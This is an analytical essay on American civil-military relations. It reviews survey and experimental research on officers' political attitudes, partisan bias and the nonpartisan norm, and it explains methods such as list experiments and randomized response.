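Brooks and Grewal analyzed responses from the TISS survey's 2,901 officers and cadets, a 2014 YouGov poll of 275 veterans, and their own 2020 survey of 770 West Point cadets. In all three, people who thought military culture superior were less likely to see civilian leaders as legitimate and more likely to favor actions that undermine civilian control. Brooks and Grewal describe the correlations as large and robust.

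A correlation of this kind can arise without one belief causing the other. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 officers, 600 are Republicans, of whom 80 percent think military culture superior and 60 percent want generals to insist on an exit strategy. Among the other 400, the figures are 40 and 30 percent. The two opinions are unrelated among the Republicans and among the others. Yet in the group as a whole, 52.5 percent of those who think military culture superior want generals to insist, compared with 40 percent of the rest, a difference due entirely to party.

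A researcher can check for this by comparing officers within the same party. The survey dates also help, because Republican officers had a partisan reason to resent the president in 1998 and 2014, under Clinton and Obama, but much less of one in 2020, under Trump. The correlation also appeared among the 2020 cadets, so Republicans' dislike of Democratic presidents probably doesn't fully explain it. It is harder to rule out reverse causation, in which officers who have lost patience with politicians come to think less of the society that elected them. All three surveys measured what people favored, which may differ from what they would do.

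*The civil-military gap in the United States* (Szayna et al., 2007), an Army-sponsored study by the research organization RAND, had earlier drawn a less worrying conclusion from the TISS data. RAND found various differences between military and civilian respondents, but reported that these mostly disappeared on the attitudes that matter for civilian control and military effectiveness. This doesn't contradict Brooks and Grewal's findings, because RAND compared the military with civilians, while Brooks and Grewal compared officers with other officers. Officers as a group could support civilian control about as much as civilians do, even if officers who think themselves superior support it less than other officers do.

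### Military exceptionalism since 2017

Bryant, Swaney and Urben surveyed 1,218 officers and cadets on the same subject between 2017 and 2020. Only 25 percent agreed that "military culture is generally superior to the rest of society today," and 43 percent disagreed. Compared with the 77 percent in the TISS survey, the 25 percent looks like a sharp drop in self-regard.

The results probably don't show a decline, because the two statements are quite different. An officer might think civilians would benefit from more military punctuality and loyalty but not call military culture superior, because that sounds arrogant. About a third of the later respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. The results don't show an increase either. Bryant, Swaney and Urben write of a growing sense of exceptionalism, but they asked their question only in this one survey.

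About 31 percent of Republicans thought military culture was superior, compared with 15 percent of Democrats. White respondents were also more likely to think so than Black respondents, by 27 to 14 percent. More Democrats than Republicans wanted the military to reflect society (79 percent compared with 64 percent). Only 56 percent of Black respondents would encourage a young person close to them to join, compared with 77 percent of white respondents. There were only about 95 Black respondents, but a 21-point difference is too large to be explained by chance.

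So the officer corps has a gap of its own, which a single figure for "officers" hides.

The survey also had some reassuring results. Only 11 percent of the mid-career and senior officers thought that people who haven't served should generally not question or criticize the military, compared with 30 percent of the cadets. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* suggests that officers learn the profession's norms during their careers. That is plausible, but the cadets who agreed may be the ones who will leave early, or cadets in 2000 may have been less likely to agree than cadets in 2017.

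### Officers and the public on foreign policy

Much of the writing on the gap compares officers with civilian leaders and includes little about everyone else. Zwald and Berejikian (2022), in *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, instead compared 470 active-duty officers with a representative sample of the public. They asked when military force is useful, how involved the United States should be in the world, how its security will change over the next decade, and what will cause future wars and what those wars will cost.

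Zwald and Berejikian were testing the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), that American society is liberal and the military mind is conservative. They confirmed parts of this contrast but found important differences that did not fit it. A single scale from liberal to conservative, which is how most people picture the gap, is evidently too simple for foreign policy. An officer and a civilian could both favor an active role abroad but disagree completely about whether force would work.

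### Whether a gap is dangerous

Huntington saw the difference as largely desirable. He thought a military that stood apart from society and saw its role in strictly military terms would stay politically neutral and be easier for civilians to direct. The party figures would have been a problem for him, though, since an officer corps with eight Republicans for every Democrat does not look very neutral. The sociologist Morris Janowitz thought civilian control depended on officers sharing the values of their society and changing as it changed, so he saw a wide gap in values as a warning.

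The TISS researchers took a position between the two. Feaver told The Duke Chronicle that not all gaps are bad. According to a review by Stavridis (2002), the editors of the project's book, *Soldiers and Civilians*, wrote that no problem was urgent enough to need a drastic response. Yet according to the publisher's summary of the book (Feaver and Kohn), the contributors concluded that the divisions had already undermined cooperation and harmed military effectiveness. Establishing that would require evidence that the divisions made a particular operation or policy go worse, which a survey of opinions can't provide by itself.

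Kohn made that case from recent history. He feared that the military had become influential enough to impose its own view on many policies, and that the Clinton White House, frightened of another fight like the one over gay service, had stopped trying to change anything important. He did not expect a coup. The National Interest's *Why the Gap Matters* likewise warned against assuming that all is well if nobody is planning one. It accepted that soldiers have to differ from civilians in some ways, but complained that officers had lost sight of the limits of their role. For instance, sources on the Joint Chiefs told reporters that nobody had made a compelling case that the 1999 Kosovo war was in the national interest, which was for the president to decide.

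The fullest reply came from Hooker (2003), an Army colonel, in *Soldiers of the State*. He argued that the military has to put the group before the individual because it must persuade people to risk death, and that the public understands this and trusts the military anyway. He added that Americans on the coasts and in the heartland also disagree about values, and nobody calls that a threat to the state. He saw no sharp disagreement between officers and other Americans on the rule of law, individual rights or civilian control.

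Hooker then described how the military had acted when it lost an argument. Clinton cut the forces well below the level General Colin Powell had recommended, kept troops in Bosnia far longer than he had promised, and put off buying new equipment to pay for operations the Joint Chiefs had often opposed. The chiefs argued their case each time and then carried out the decision.

This is good evidence that officers who differ from a president in party and values can still obey him. It is weaker evidence against Kohn, whose main concern was what happens before a decision. If a president drops a plan because the generals might revolt, there is no order to disobey, so the record shows no disobedience. But Kohn may overstate the generals' power. He himself says the Clinton administration neither knew nor cared much about military affairs, so some of what he blames on that power may have resulted from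 the president's lack of interest.

The later record hasn't settled the matter. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Rosa Brooks (2025) reviewed civil-military relations since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and found them complex and sometimes contradictory, with no steady decline.

An officer can hold strong political views and still believe they should not be expressed at work. Tom Wall, a former Army battalion commander who had joined in the mid-1970s, told The Christian Science Monitor that he had never heard colleagues openly criticize a commander in chief at work until Clinton was elected. He shared some of their feelings but thought an officer should save them for home.

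## Surveys of whether officers accept the nonpartisan norm

Wall believed that officers should save their political feelings for home, a norm that officers of either party could accept. Unlike a personal preference, a norm depends partly on what people expect of one another, so researchers who want to measure it have to ask officers about their colleagues as well as themselves.

### Turning a norm into questions

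Some scholars treat norms as patterns in what people do, and others treat them as beliefs about what people should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, either approach at best partly explains why people conform. For example, most students at a war college may drink coffee every morning without anyone thinking they should. An officer may also think soldiers shouldn't vote, as George Marshall apparently did, when almost nobody else expects them to abstain.

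In *Measuring Social Norms*, Bicchieri (2016) sets three conditions for a norm that people follow: they believe that enough others follow the rule, they believe that enough others think they should follow it or will punish them if they don't, and they prefer to follow it because of those two beliefs. By this definition, an officer who would stay silent even if every colleague were campaigning is acting on a personal conviction rather than following a norm.

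A questionnaire for officers can cover most of this with three kinds of question:

| Subject | Example | What the answer can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What I think is proper | Should active-duty members refrain from publicly criticizing senior civilian officials? | Some officers say yes because they know they should |
| What my peers do | Have you ever seen active-duty friends share rude comments about the president online? | How many friends did it, and how often |
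| What happens to someone who breaks the rule | If a major in your unit posted such a comment, would a superior say anything? | The superior might act differently when it happened |

The first two examples are adapted from the questionnaire behind *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint*. The third is invented because that questionnaire had no question about consequences, which is a common omission. *What are social norms* (Mackie, Moneti and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 173 studies of norms in many fields and found that most did not discuss what group members expect of one another.

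The omission matters because officers may still support a rule after they have stopped enforcing it. *Speaking Out*, an article on retired generals (Brooks, Robinson and Urben 2023), calls a norm robust when officers have deeply internalized it and expect serious consequences for violating it, violations are rare, and the profession deals with them quickly. It describes a norm as close to death when violations are frequent and have few or no consequences for the violator. If 90 percent of a class said that officers should not insult the president, but hardly anyone thought a superior would object, the usual questions would make the norm look robust.

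Court-martial records wouldn't reveal the problem either if most enforcement is informal. Drawing on interviews, Spears (2024) argues in the dissertation *Norms over policy* that social pressure does more than written policy to keep service members quiet about politics. Asking officers what they expect from their colleagues may be the only practical way to detect that pressure.

The closest question in the 2017–20 questionnaire asks how often respondents feel uncomfortable expressing political opinions at work. The answers are hard to interpret, since some officers may be uncomfortable because their colleagues disapprove of any political talk, and others because their colleagues would disapprove of a Democrat. Earlier research cited in the article found that Democratic Army officers were more likely to feel uncomfortable than Republican ones, so the second kind of discomfort is probably common.

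Small changes in wording also change what a question measures. The questionnaire asks whether active-duty members should refrain from publicly criticizing senior civilians, and then whether they should be "allowed" to express their political views in public like every other citizen. An officer could agree with both, thinking it fine to write to a newspaper in favor of lower taxes but wrong to insult the defense secretary. The word "allowed" also makes the second question partly about legal rights, and an officer may defend a right that he or she would never use. Some people agree with almost any statement, so using only the first question would overstate support for the norm, and using only the second would understate it.

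Officers can also misjudge each other's views. Suppose 90 percent of a class think rude posts are wrong, but the average student guesses that only half do. Students who would like to object may then keep quiet, and the posts continue although nearly everyone dislikes them. To detect this misjudgment, a researcher would have to ask students for both their own view and their guess at the class's answer.

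### What West Point cadets thought proper

The most detailed American survey on these questions covered West Point cadets, who were not yet officers. In *What Makes a Military Professional?*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2022) analyzed answers that 1,468 cadets gave in December 2019 and January 2020. The cadets were in their second and third years, according to Military Times (2020). West Point takes in about 1,200 cadets a year, so the survey reached well over half of the two classes. Golby told the newspaper that samples this good were extremely rare for political subjects and becoming rarer.

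The researchers compared the cadets' answers with Huntington's ideal officer, who leaves the decision to go to war to civilians, expects to run the war once it starts, and stays out of party politics. Urben later reported that 57 percent of the cadets agreed that a defense secretary should have served in uniform to be respected in the job. Half agreed that it is good for the country to have more retired generals and admirals as cabinet secretaries or senior political appointees.

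Urben takes the first result to imply that a secretary without military experience does not merit respect from the military. But a cadet might have been predicting that soldiers will not listen to someone who has never served, while thinking that they should. A clearer questionnaire would ask separately whether a secretary who never served deserves the same respect and whether soldiers would give it.

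The question about appointees has a similar problem. Urben argues that appointing retired generals blurs the line between the military and partisan politics, but a cadet might favor it because they think retired generals know a lot about defense. Both results are worrying for civilian control, since they suggest that many cadets want people like themselves in charge. But they are weak evidence about the nonpartisan norm, because a cadet could give either answer without caring which party was in power.

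On a question much closer to that norm, the cadets were stricter than Directive 1344.10. Only 13 percent thought it was all right for service members to discuss politics on social media. The academies had been stressing conduct on social media, so some cadets may have given the answer they had learned. But knowing the right answer is at least a start, and Urben counted this as a success for West Point's teaching.

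The finding that 28 percent of cadets indicated they would not "resist civilian orders that threaten the country's democratic traditions" caused more alarm. The survey's first write-up, *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), treated this preference for following orders as a cause for concern. Eugene Fidell, a military lawyer, told Military Times, with some justification, that the question was vague. An order to seize ballot boxes and an order to stand behind the president at a rally might both threaten democratic traditions. A cadet who believed, like Urben, that service members may not choose which lawful orders to obey could reasonably have been among the 28 percent.

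Brooks and colleagues also grouped cadets by how their answers fitted together, classing them as orthodox, unorthodox, inconsistent, noncommittal or motivated. Cadets with "motivated" norms followed the rules when convenient and dropped them when the rules clashed with their party loyalties. About a quarter of the cadets, roughly 370 people, fell into this group.

This may be the survey's most useful finding, because a simple percentage would not show it. A Republican cadet might agree that generals should not criticize a president but make an exception when the president is a Democrat. That cadet would be counted as a supporter of the norm if the question mentioned no party. *Following Orders or Following the Oath?* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, calls this "selective endorsement" and reports supporting evidence from a list experiment, which conceals each person's answer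 to a sensitive question.

The survey can't show how West Point affected the cadets' beliefs. Golby guessed that those who put orders ahead of democratic traditions had probably arrived with that attitude, but checking this would require surveying cadets in their first week and again before graduation. It is also unclear how well the results apply to serving officers. Urben says that West Point teaches these norms more thoroughly than the Army does at any later point in a career, so cadets might know the rules better than a captain who last discussed them years ago, but they have had little time to practice them.

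### Rude comments by friends

An officer who has insulted the president online has an obvious reason not to say so in a survey. Urben avoided the problem by asking about other people. In her December 2015 survey of social media use, she asked more than 500 students and cadets what their friends posted. Urben (2016), in *Think Before You Post*, reported the share who said that active-duty friends had made or shared insulting, rude or disdainful comments about:

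- the president (34 percent);
- specific elected leaders (35 percent);
- politicians running for office (50 percent).

Such a question doesn't require respondents to reveal anything about themselves or name the friend, so they have less reason to lie. They may still have differed in what they noticed. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report these comments. In 2015, a joke about President Obama may have seemed harmless to a Republican but insulting to a Democrat.

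The larger difficulty is that these percentages count people who saw a comment, and a reader can easily mistake them for the percentage who wrote one. Suppose a respondent has *k* active-duty friends online, and a share *q* of all active-duty people post something rude. If friends are a random mix of such people, and the respondent sees everything they post, the chance of having seen at least one rude comment is

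1 − (1 − q)^k

The chance reaches 35 percent when *q* is about 0.9 percent for an officer with 50 friends, or about 4 percent for one with ten. So if officers have 50 friends each, a third of them could truthfully report a rude friend even if 99 of every 100 service members were never rude.

Many respondents can also be describing the same friend, since students at a war college tend to know the same people. Among 500 respondents, 35 percent is 175, and in the extreme case all 175 could have been thinking of one officer. The question can also understate the behavior, because a respondent with twenty rude friends counts the same as a respondent with one. The survey shows that many respondents had seen such comments but gives little indication of how many people made them.

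The same arithmetic affects Urben's comparison with civilians. Respondents indicated that their civilian friends were twice as likely as their military friends to make rude comments about elected leaders. Military members may be more restrained, but a respondent with 50 military friends and 140 civilian friends would be twice as likely to have seen a rude comment from a civilian friend even if both groups were equally rude.

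A better version would ask respondents how many active-duty friends they follow and how many of those friends posted such a comment in the past month. It could also ask about a single friend chosen by an arbitrary rule, such as the one whose birthday comes next. Popular officers would still be counted too often, because more people are friends with them.

Some of the behavior in the survey broke no rule. According to *Sound Off*, 75 percent of respondents had seen fellow officers share politically charged links or posts, which the directive often permits. Urben's 2025 essay describes rude comments about the president and other elected leaders as punishable under Article 88, but the offense is narrower than that. Article 88 doesn't cover sergeants, and some of the friends who made the comments may have been sergeants. It also doesn't protect candidates as such, and they were the most common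 target.

Pressuring a colleague about how to vote is a clearer breach of the norm. Just Security's *Losing Our Profession* cites a survey in which 27 percent of officers said another officer had tried to influence their vote in the 2008 election. The question concerns the respondent's own experience, so the answers depend less on what people happen to notice online. The result doesn't show how many officers did this, since one battalion commander can lobby a dozen captains. It also doesn't distinguish a commander's hint from a friend's argument, although the first is much more serious.

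### New members, long-serving members and civilians

To find out whether military members are becoming more political, a researcher needs answers to the same questions over several years and a comparison with civilians. Lythgoe (2023), in *Are the U.S. Military's Nonpartisan Norms Eroding?*, got both from the 2008 to 2018 Cooperative Congressional Election Surveys, large national surveys whose respondents include some people in the military. Each survey had different respondents, so he could track changes in groups but not in individuals.

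He found that military members became more likely to identify with a party over the decade, but those who did were no more strongly attached to it. Members also became more politically active than civilians, but only because civilians became less active. In a hypothetical case where 30 percent of both groups were active in 2008 and the civilian share fell to 22 percent over the next ten years, an eight-point gap would open even if the military share stayed the same.

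Lythgoe also found that members with more time in the military were less partisan and less active than newer ones. The newer members were also more partisan and more active than civilians of the same age. Without that comparison, the difference between new and long-serving members might only reflect a difference between young and old Americans.

Suppose the figures for political activity looked like this (they are invented):

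| | Military members | Civilians of the same age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age 22 | 40% | 25% |
| Age 40 | 35% | 35% |

Older civilians are ten points more active than younger ones, but older service members are five points less active than younger members. Something about the military must account for this difference, and there are at least three possible explanations: years of service may teach restraint, the most political people may leave early, or today's recruits may be more political than the 40-year-olds were when they joined. The first would be a good sign for the norm, but the third would suggest that it may weaken in the future.

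A single survey can't separate age from generation, because everyone who is 40 in the same year was born at about the same time. Age and length of service are also hard to separate, because most people join when they are young. Comparing people who joined late with others of the same age helps. If 32-year-olds with two years of service are more politically active than 32-year-olds with ten, age can't be the reason.

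| Possible explanation | Comparison that would test it |
| --- | --- |
| People change as they get older | Members and civilians born in the same years, surveyed repeatedly |
| Service teaches restraint | The same members in their first year and ten years later, including those who have left |
| Political people leave early | First-year answers of those who later left and those who stayed |
| Recruits have become more political | New members of the same age in successive years |

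Lythgoe's data can help with the first and last comparisons, but the other two require surveys that follow individuals. Even then, a heated election could make everyone more political for a year, so relying on only two dates would be unwise.

Lythgoe's study is also limited as evidence about officers because it covers military members in general, most of whom are not officers. It measures party identification and political activity, and Lythgoe infers the strength of the norm from these. He quotes Kohn's definition, under which the norm rules out even party affiliation, so any rise in the number of partisans counts as erosion. But if the norm only requires members to keep their preferences out of public and professional life, as Urben's 2025 account suggests, the same rise is not evidence of erosion. Lythgoe's dissertation, *The Soldier and the Citizen* (2022), supports this narrower version.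 It found that members have partisan biases like other Americans, but that the norm can reduce those biases when members are reminded of it.

### Whether the norm is eroding

Urben argues that the norm has steadily weakened over the past half-century. Her evidence about serving members includes the rise in party identification since 1976, officers' open disrespect for President Clinton, the rude comments on social media, and Lythgoe's finding about junior members. She treats retired generals' behavior as the most damaging part of the decline, but they are a separate group with fewer rules to follow.

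This evidence is weaker than it first appears, and Lythgoe called his own evidence mixed. Identifying with a party is a preference and does not in itself violate the nonpartisan norm. The incidents under Clinton did violate it, but *Speaking Out* cautions that a single lapse may not be enough to show that a norm is weakening.

The survey results on rude comments don't show the norm weakening either. Urben reports that about a third of respondents had seen active-duty friends disparage the president and other elected leaders under Obama, and about a third had under Trump. That is a large share, but it didn't grow, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Social media may have made an old habit visible, since spoken insults left no record, though an insult that hundreds of people can read also does more damage than one spoken in a bar.

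Urben also argued in 2016 that successive chairmen of the Joint Chiefs would not have kept reminding the troops to stay out of politics unless there was a problem. That is plausible, but defending a norm also helps maintain it, so if the chairmen had said nothing, a critic could have cited that as evidence of decline.

The best test would be to ask officers of the same rank, at the same schools, the same questions about proper conduct over several decades. Some of the data for a partial test already exist, because the 2017–20 questionnaire repeated questions from the 1998–99 TISS survey, including those on when generals should "insist" and whether partisan politics motivates civilians' instructions. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* reported only a handful of the answers. Comparing the rest with the TISS answers would show whether officers' views on civilian control had changed, although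 the two surveys covered different mixes of schools and services.

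## Experiments that test officers for partisan bias

Survey experiments are a better way than direct questions to find out whether officers treat both parties alike, because few people will admit to a double standard and some don't notice their own. The researcher writes two versions of a question that differ only in which party benefits, and gives each respondent one at random.

Suppose the question is whether a major may give a talk at a party's fundraising dinner. Half the officers read about a Republican dinner and half about a Democratic one. The figures below are invented and show how many approve:

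| | Republican dinner | Democratic dinner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican officers | 40% | 20% |
| Democratic officers | 20% | 40% |

If the group has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, 30 percent approve of each dinner and the officers look fair. Researchers therefore compare answers about the respondent's own party with answers about the other party, which here gives a bias of 20 points. The method can measure bias only in groups, because researchers can't tell whether a Republican who approves of the Republican dinner would have approved of the Democratic one too.

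### The Naval War College experiment

Hanson and Knuppe (2024), in *Polarization versus Professionalism*, applied this design to the question of whether to send the Army against a violent crowd. They surveyed about 800 registered voters in March 2022 and 137 officers at the Naval War College in May and September of that year. The officers came from all the services and were taking year-long courses. Nearly all had served for at least ten years.

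Respondents read two scenarios set in what was then the future:

- In 2028, the presidential election comes down to fewer than 1,000 votes in Wisconsin. The losing candidate won't concede, and news organizations have raised serious doubts about the count. A crowd of the loser's supporters surrounds the state capitol to stop the legislature from certifying the result, and the police may not be able to protect the governor.
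- In 2026, activists in Pittsburgh occupy a park in a dispute over the statue of a senator who may have belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. A police officer kills one of them. Over the next week protesters burn down more than twenty shops and restaurants, beat five police officers with bats and chains, and break the legs of two bystanders.

A random draw decided whether the protesters were Republicans or Democrats. Respondents then said whether they would support three responses. In the first, the president would send part of the 101st Airborne Division, with the governor's permission. Combining both scenarios, the results were:

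| Response to the protesters | Officers in favor (%) | Voters in favor (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the Army | 23 | 67 |
| Give police assault rifles and body armor | 64 | 53 |
| Encourage armed neighborhood watch groups | 6 | 37 |

The officers supported using heavily armed police against rioters more than the voters did, but they objected to using soldiers. More than half "strongly" disagreed with sending the Army.

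The protesters' party made no significant difference to the officers' responses. According to Hanson and Knuppe's supplement, 27 percent would have sent troops to the capitol against their own party's supporters and 19 percent against the other party's. In the riot scenario, the figures were 26 percent against their own party's supporters and 31 percent against the other party's. The two gaps run in opposite directions, as chance differences often do.

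Officers with more than 20 years' service were the most opposed to sending the Army. In the capitol scenario, 13 percent of them supported it, compared with 28 percent of officers who had served less time. In the riot scenario, the figures were 18 and 33 percent. Experience could explain the difference, or people who reject the norm may have left the service. Hanson and Knuppe allow for both explanations, which could also apply to Lythgoe's comparison of new and long-serving members.

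Some officers may have opposed the deployments because they misunderstood the law. Several complained to the researchers that the scenarios were illegal under the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that limits the use of the military for policing. The act has large exceptions, and the researchers had written both scenarios to fit them. But an officer who believes that every such deployment is a crime will oppose it no matter who is protesting, and so will appear impartial in the data.

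Hanson and Knuppe doubt that knowledge explains much. Veterans and military families in the voter survey were about as willing to send troops as other voters, though they should know more than most people about the military. The argument is reasonable, but only about 9 percent of the voters were veterans, and a veteran who spent four years as a mechanic may never have heard of the Posse Comitatus Act.

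The two versions of the riot also differ in more than party. The Democrats want the statue removed and the Republicans want it kept, so a respondent might react to the cause rather than the party. Only the Republican version has a sentence in which the protesters march to City Hall and refuse to cooperate with the police. The capitol scenario is cleaner because its two versions are the same except that the parties are swapped.

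### What 137 officers can detect

"No significant difference" is weaker than "no difference," especially in a small sample. With 137 officers, about 68 read each version. If the share in favor, p, is about 0.23 in both groups, the 95 percent margin on the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(2 × p(1 − p) / 68)

The square root is about 0.072 and the margin is 0.14, or 14 points. In the capitol scenario, the officers were 8 points less willing to send troops against the other party than against their own, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 22 points less willing to 6 points more willing. In the riot scenario, it could be anywhere from 9 points less willing to 19 points more willing.

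A real bias of ten points would matter a good deal. It would mean, for example, that 18 percent of officers would send soldiers against their own side and 28 percent against the other. An experiment of this size would detect such a bias less than a third of the time. The bias would have to be about 20 points for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

The true margin is probably a little wider than 14 points, because some of the officers had no party to favor. About 41 percent called themselves independents, though Hanson and Knuppe counted those who leaned towards a party as members of it. If half of the independents leaned, about 109 officers had a party, and the margin among them was 16 points.

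The average difference across the two scenarios is under 2 points, with a margin of error of about 10 if the protesters' party was randomized separately in each scenario. This makes a very large general bias unlikely, but the results don't exclude a modest one, or a bias that appears only when an election is at stake.

Surveying more officers at the same college would not have solved the problem. About 20 percent of students responded, which implies roughly 685 students over the two years. Even if all of them had answered, the margin of error in each scenario would have been about 6 points. Researchers would need about 2,200 officers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point bias, so they would have to pool several schools or several years.

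Random assignment makes the readers of the two versions similar to each other, but it doesn't make them similar to the four fifths of students who ignored the survey. The low response rate matters little for the gap between officers and voters. For the whole student body to be as willing as the voters to send the Army, 78 percent of the non-respondents would have to be in favor, compared with 23 percent of those who answered.

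Nonresponse could matter more for bias. About 37 percent of the officers who answered were Republicans and 23 percent were Democrats. Five years earlier, Bryant and Swaney had found 55 percent and 10 percent at National Defense University. The two colleges may have different students. But if the most committed Republicans did not answer a questionnaire about politics from two academics, one of whom then taught at the college, the survey missed some of the officers most likely to show a bias.

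Voters also showed almost no partisan bias in these scenarios. Among them, 64 percent would have sent troops to the capitol against the other party and 60 percent against their own, and in the riot the figure was 73 percent for both. Voters have no professional duty to be nonpartisan, so the lack of bias among officers can't be attributed to military professionalism. Perhaps reading about broken legs and burning shops makes people stop caring which party the crowd belongs to.

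The officers' professionalism shows more clearly in their opposition to any domestic deployment of soldiers. This opposition is related to the nonpartisan norm but differs from it, because an officer could oppose every such deployment and still leak documents to help one party.

### Lythgoe's 2020 experiment

By contrast, an experiment on a milder subject found partisan bias. In *Partisan Bias Among U.S. Military Service Members and Veterans*, Lythgoe (2020) asked service members and veterans to judge whether three political activities were appropriate. Each activity helped the respondent's own party, the opposing party, or an unspecified party. Respondents judged the activities more appropriate when their own party benefited. Lythgoe also examined whether people who held nonpartisan norms were less biased, but the evidence was inconclusive.

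The version with an unspecified party is useful because it can show whether a bias comes from leniency towards one's own party or strictness towards the other. Suppose 50 percent of respondents accept an activity when it helps their own party, 40 percent when the party is unspecified, and 39 percent when it helps the other party. Those respondents are lenient towards their own party. If the figures were 41, 40 and 30 percent, they would instead be strict towards the other party. An experiment without the unspecified version would find a gap of about 11 points in both cases. Zyla (2024), in *Partisan Bias in Episodes of Political Violence*, similarly gave some civilians a neutral version of a story about threats to a professor.

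### Why the two experiments disagree

The obvious explanation is that the two studies surveyed different people. Lythgoe's respondents included veterans, who are free of most of the rules and may have left the military decades ago. The Naval War College students were mid-career and senior officers. If restraint grows with rank, or if less restrained officers don't reach those ranks, the students should be less biased.

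That can't be the full explanation, because ordinary voters also showed hardly any bias in the Naval War College scenarios. The task probably matters more. Whether an activity is "appropriate" is a matter of taste as much as rules, so people can be lenient with their own side without noticing. A question about sending paratroopers leaves less room for such leniency. About three quarters of the officers opposed sending the Army under any version of the question, so the protesters' party could easily change only a minority of answers.

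The order of the questions may also have affected the results. Before they reached the scenarios, Hanson and Knuppe's respondents answered a dozen questions about relations between military and civilian leaders, such as whether a senior officer may take a disagreement with the president to the news media. These questions may well have reminded officers of their professional ethics, and that sort of reminder reduced bias in Lythgoe's dissertation.

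A poll about illegal orders shows how strongly such reminders can affect answers. The Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst (2025) surveyed 818 active-duty service members. According to Katie Couric Media's *Just Follow Orders or Obey the Law?*, 69 percent of those asked first about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city said they would obey it. Troops who had already answered questions about their duty to disobey unlawful orders were much more likely to refuse. In another question, a reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 points.

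A researcher could easily check whether this happened at the Naval War College by repeating the survey and giving half the officers the scenarios first. If bias appeared only in that half, officers would seem to know the norm but not always have it in mind, and a commander could do something about that.

The stakes of a real decision are harder to reproduce. Lythgoe's respondents judged activities that might seem harmless, while the Naval War College officers considered the possible overturning of an election, which may have made them more careful. But neither group had anything to lose by answering. Hanson and Knuppe (2024) acknowledge in *Who Would Support Deploying the Military to Domestic Protests?* that opinions can change during a crisis. An officer can oppose a deployment on a questionnaire without having to say so to a president who controls the officer's next promotion.

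My best guess is that the results differed because of the task, and that the reminders contributed. But the Naval War College sample was small, so both groups may have had a bias of five or ten points that only one experiment could detect.

### Orders from an anti-democratic president

Some experiments vary something other than which party benefits. In *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (2026), Oberfield examined how American service members would respond to a president who acted against democracy. Some remained committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying. Respondents became more willing to disobey unlawful orders when they learned that a bipartisan Congress had spoken up for democracy. A similar message from military leaders had no effect.

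Support from both parties may reassure service members that refusing an order would not mean taking a side. To test this, a researcher would need to add a third message, from members of only one party, and check whether it influenced only service members of that party.

Party conflict can also affect soldiers without making them favor a party. PoliSciData's *Partisan Bickering Lowers Soldiers' Will to Fight in South Korea* describes two experiments in which cadets and soldiers read about political parties disagreeing over whether to start a war. Reading about the disagreement made them less willing to fight.

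### List experiments

Changing the party in a question hides the purpose of the study, but each officer still gives an answer that someone could trace. A list experiment hides the answer itself. The researcher divides the respondents into two groups at random and gives one group a list of harmless statements:

- I have lived in more than five states.
- I drink coffee every day.
- I own a motorcycle.
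- I have run a marathon.

The other group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I would be slower to carry out an order from a president I voted against." Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them, so an officer who answers "three" does not reveal which three.

Suppose 600 officers take part, 300 in each group. The first group's average is 1.6 and the second's is 1.9. Because the groups were formed at random, they should have about the same number of coffee drinkers and motorcyclists, so the extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement, which means about 30 percent of officers agree with it.

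The protection fails for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that every statement applies. A good list therefore includes statements that rarely apply to the same person. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they read the other four.

It costs a great deal of precision. Most of the variation in the counts comes from coffee and motorcycles, which the researcher doesn't care about. If the counts typically differ from the average by about 1 (a standard deviation of 1), the margin on the 30 percent is

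1.96 × √(1/300 + 1/300)

or 16 points. The true share could be 14 percent or 46 percent. A direct question to the same 600 officers would have a margin of less than 4 points, though its answers might be dishonest.

Brooks and colleagues included a list experiment in their West Point survey. When the cadets could obscure their preferences, many supported following civilian orders, even ones at odds with democratic traditions. The researchers added that partisan dynamics "may play a role" in how cadets respond.

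The cautious wording may reflect the wide margins of error. With 735 cadets in each group and the same spread of counts, the margin for the whole sample would be about 10 points. But Military Times reported that 57 percent of the cadets were Republicans and 24 percent were Democrats, which leaves only about 176 Democrats in each group. The margin would be 21 points for Democrats alone and about 25 for the difference between Democrats and Republicans, so the experiment could detect only a very large partisan difference.

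### Randomized response

Randomized response uses a die rather than a list to conceal each person's answer. Stutts and Reinfurt, who reviewed the method for use in highway safety research, trace it to Warner in 1965 and describe field studies on abortion and drug use. In Warner's version, each officer rolls a die in private. An officer who rolls a six answers "true" or "false" to the statement "I would be slower to carry out an order from a president I voted against." An officer who rolls any other number answers the opposite statement, "I would not be slower." The researcher hears the answer but doesn't see the die, so can't tell which statement the officer answered.

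Let E be the share of officers who would be slower, and p the chance of getting the first statement, here 1/6. The share who answer "true," T, is

T = pE + (1 − p)(1 − E)

Rearranging gives

E = (T + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 380 of 600 officers answer "true," T is 0.633 and E is 0.30. The researcher learns that about 180 of the officers would be slower, but not which ones.

The die adds less noise than the list does. For 600 officers, of whom 30 percent would be slower, the methods compare as follows:

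| Method | Margin of error | Officers needed to match the direct question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | about 4 points | 600 |
| Randomized response | about 6 points | about 1,500 |
| List experiment | about 16 points | about 11,400 |

Randomized response looks much better on these figures, but officers have to understand the instructions, trust that nobody can see the die, and say "true" to a statement that may embarrass them. It also protects officers unevenly. In the example, 150 of the 220 officers who answer "false" would be slower to obey, so a "false" answer raises the chance that a particular officer is one of them from 30 to 68 percent. Officers with some training in statistics might work this out and answer "true" whatever they roll. A die with chances closer to even would protect them better but widen the margin of error.

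Military researchers became interested in these problems early because they wanted to know how many soldiers used drugs. Brown (1974) compared rates of drug use in the Army from anonymous questionnaires and in-depth interviews, and assumed that the method with the highest rate was probably the most valid. The organization that published the study tested a form of randomized response the following year.

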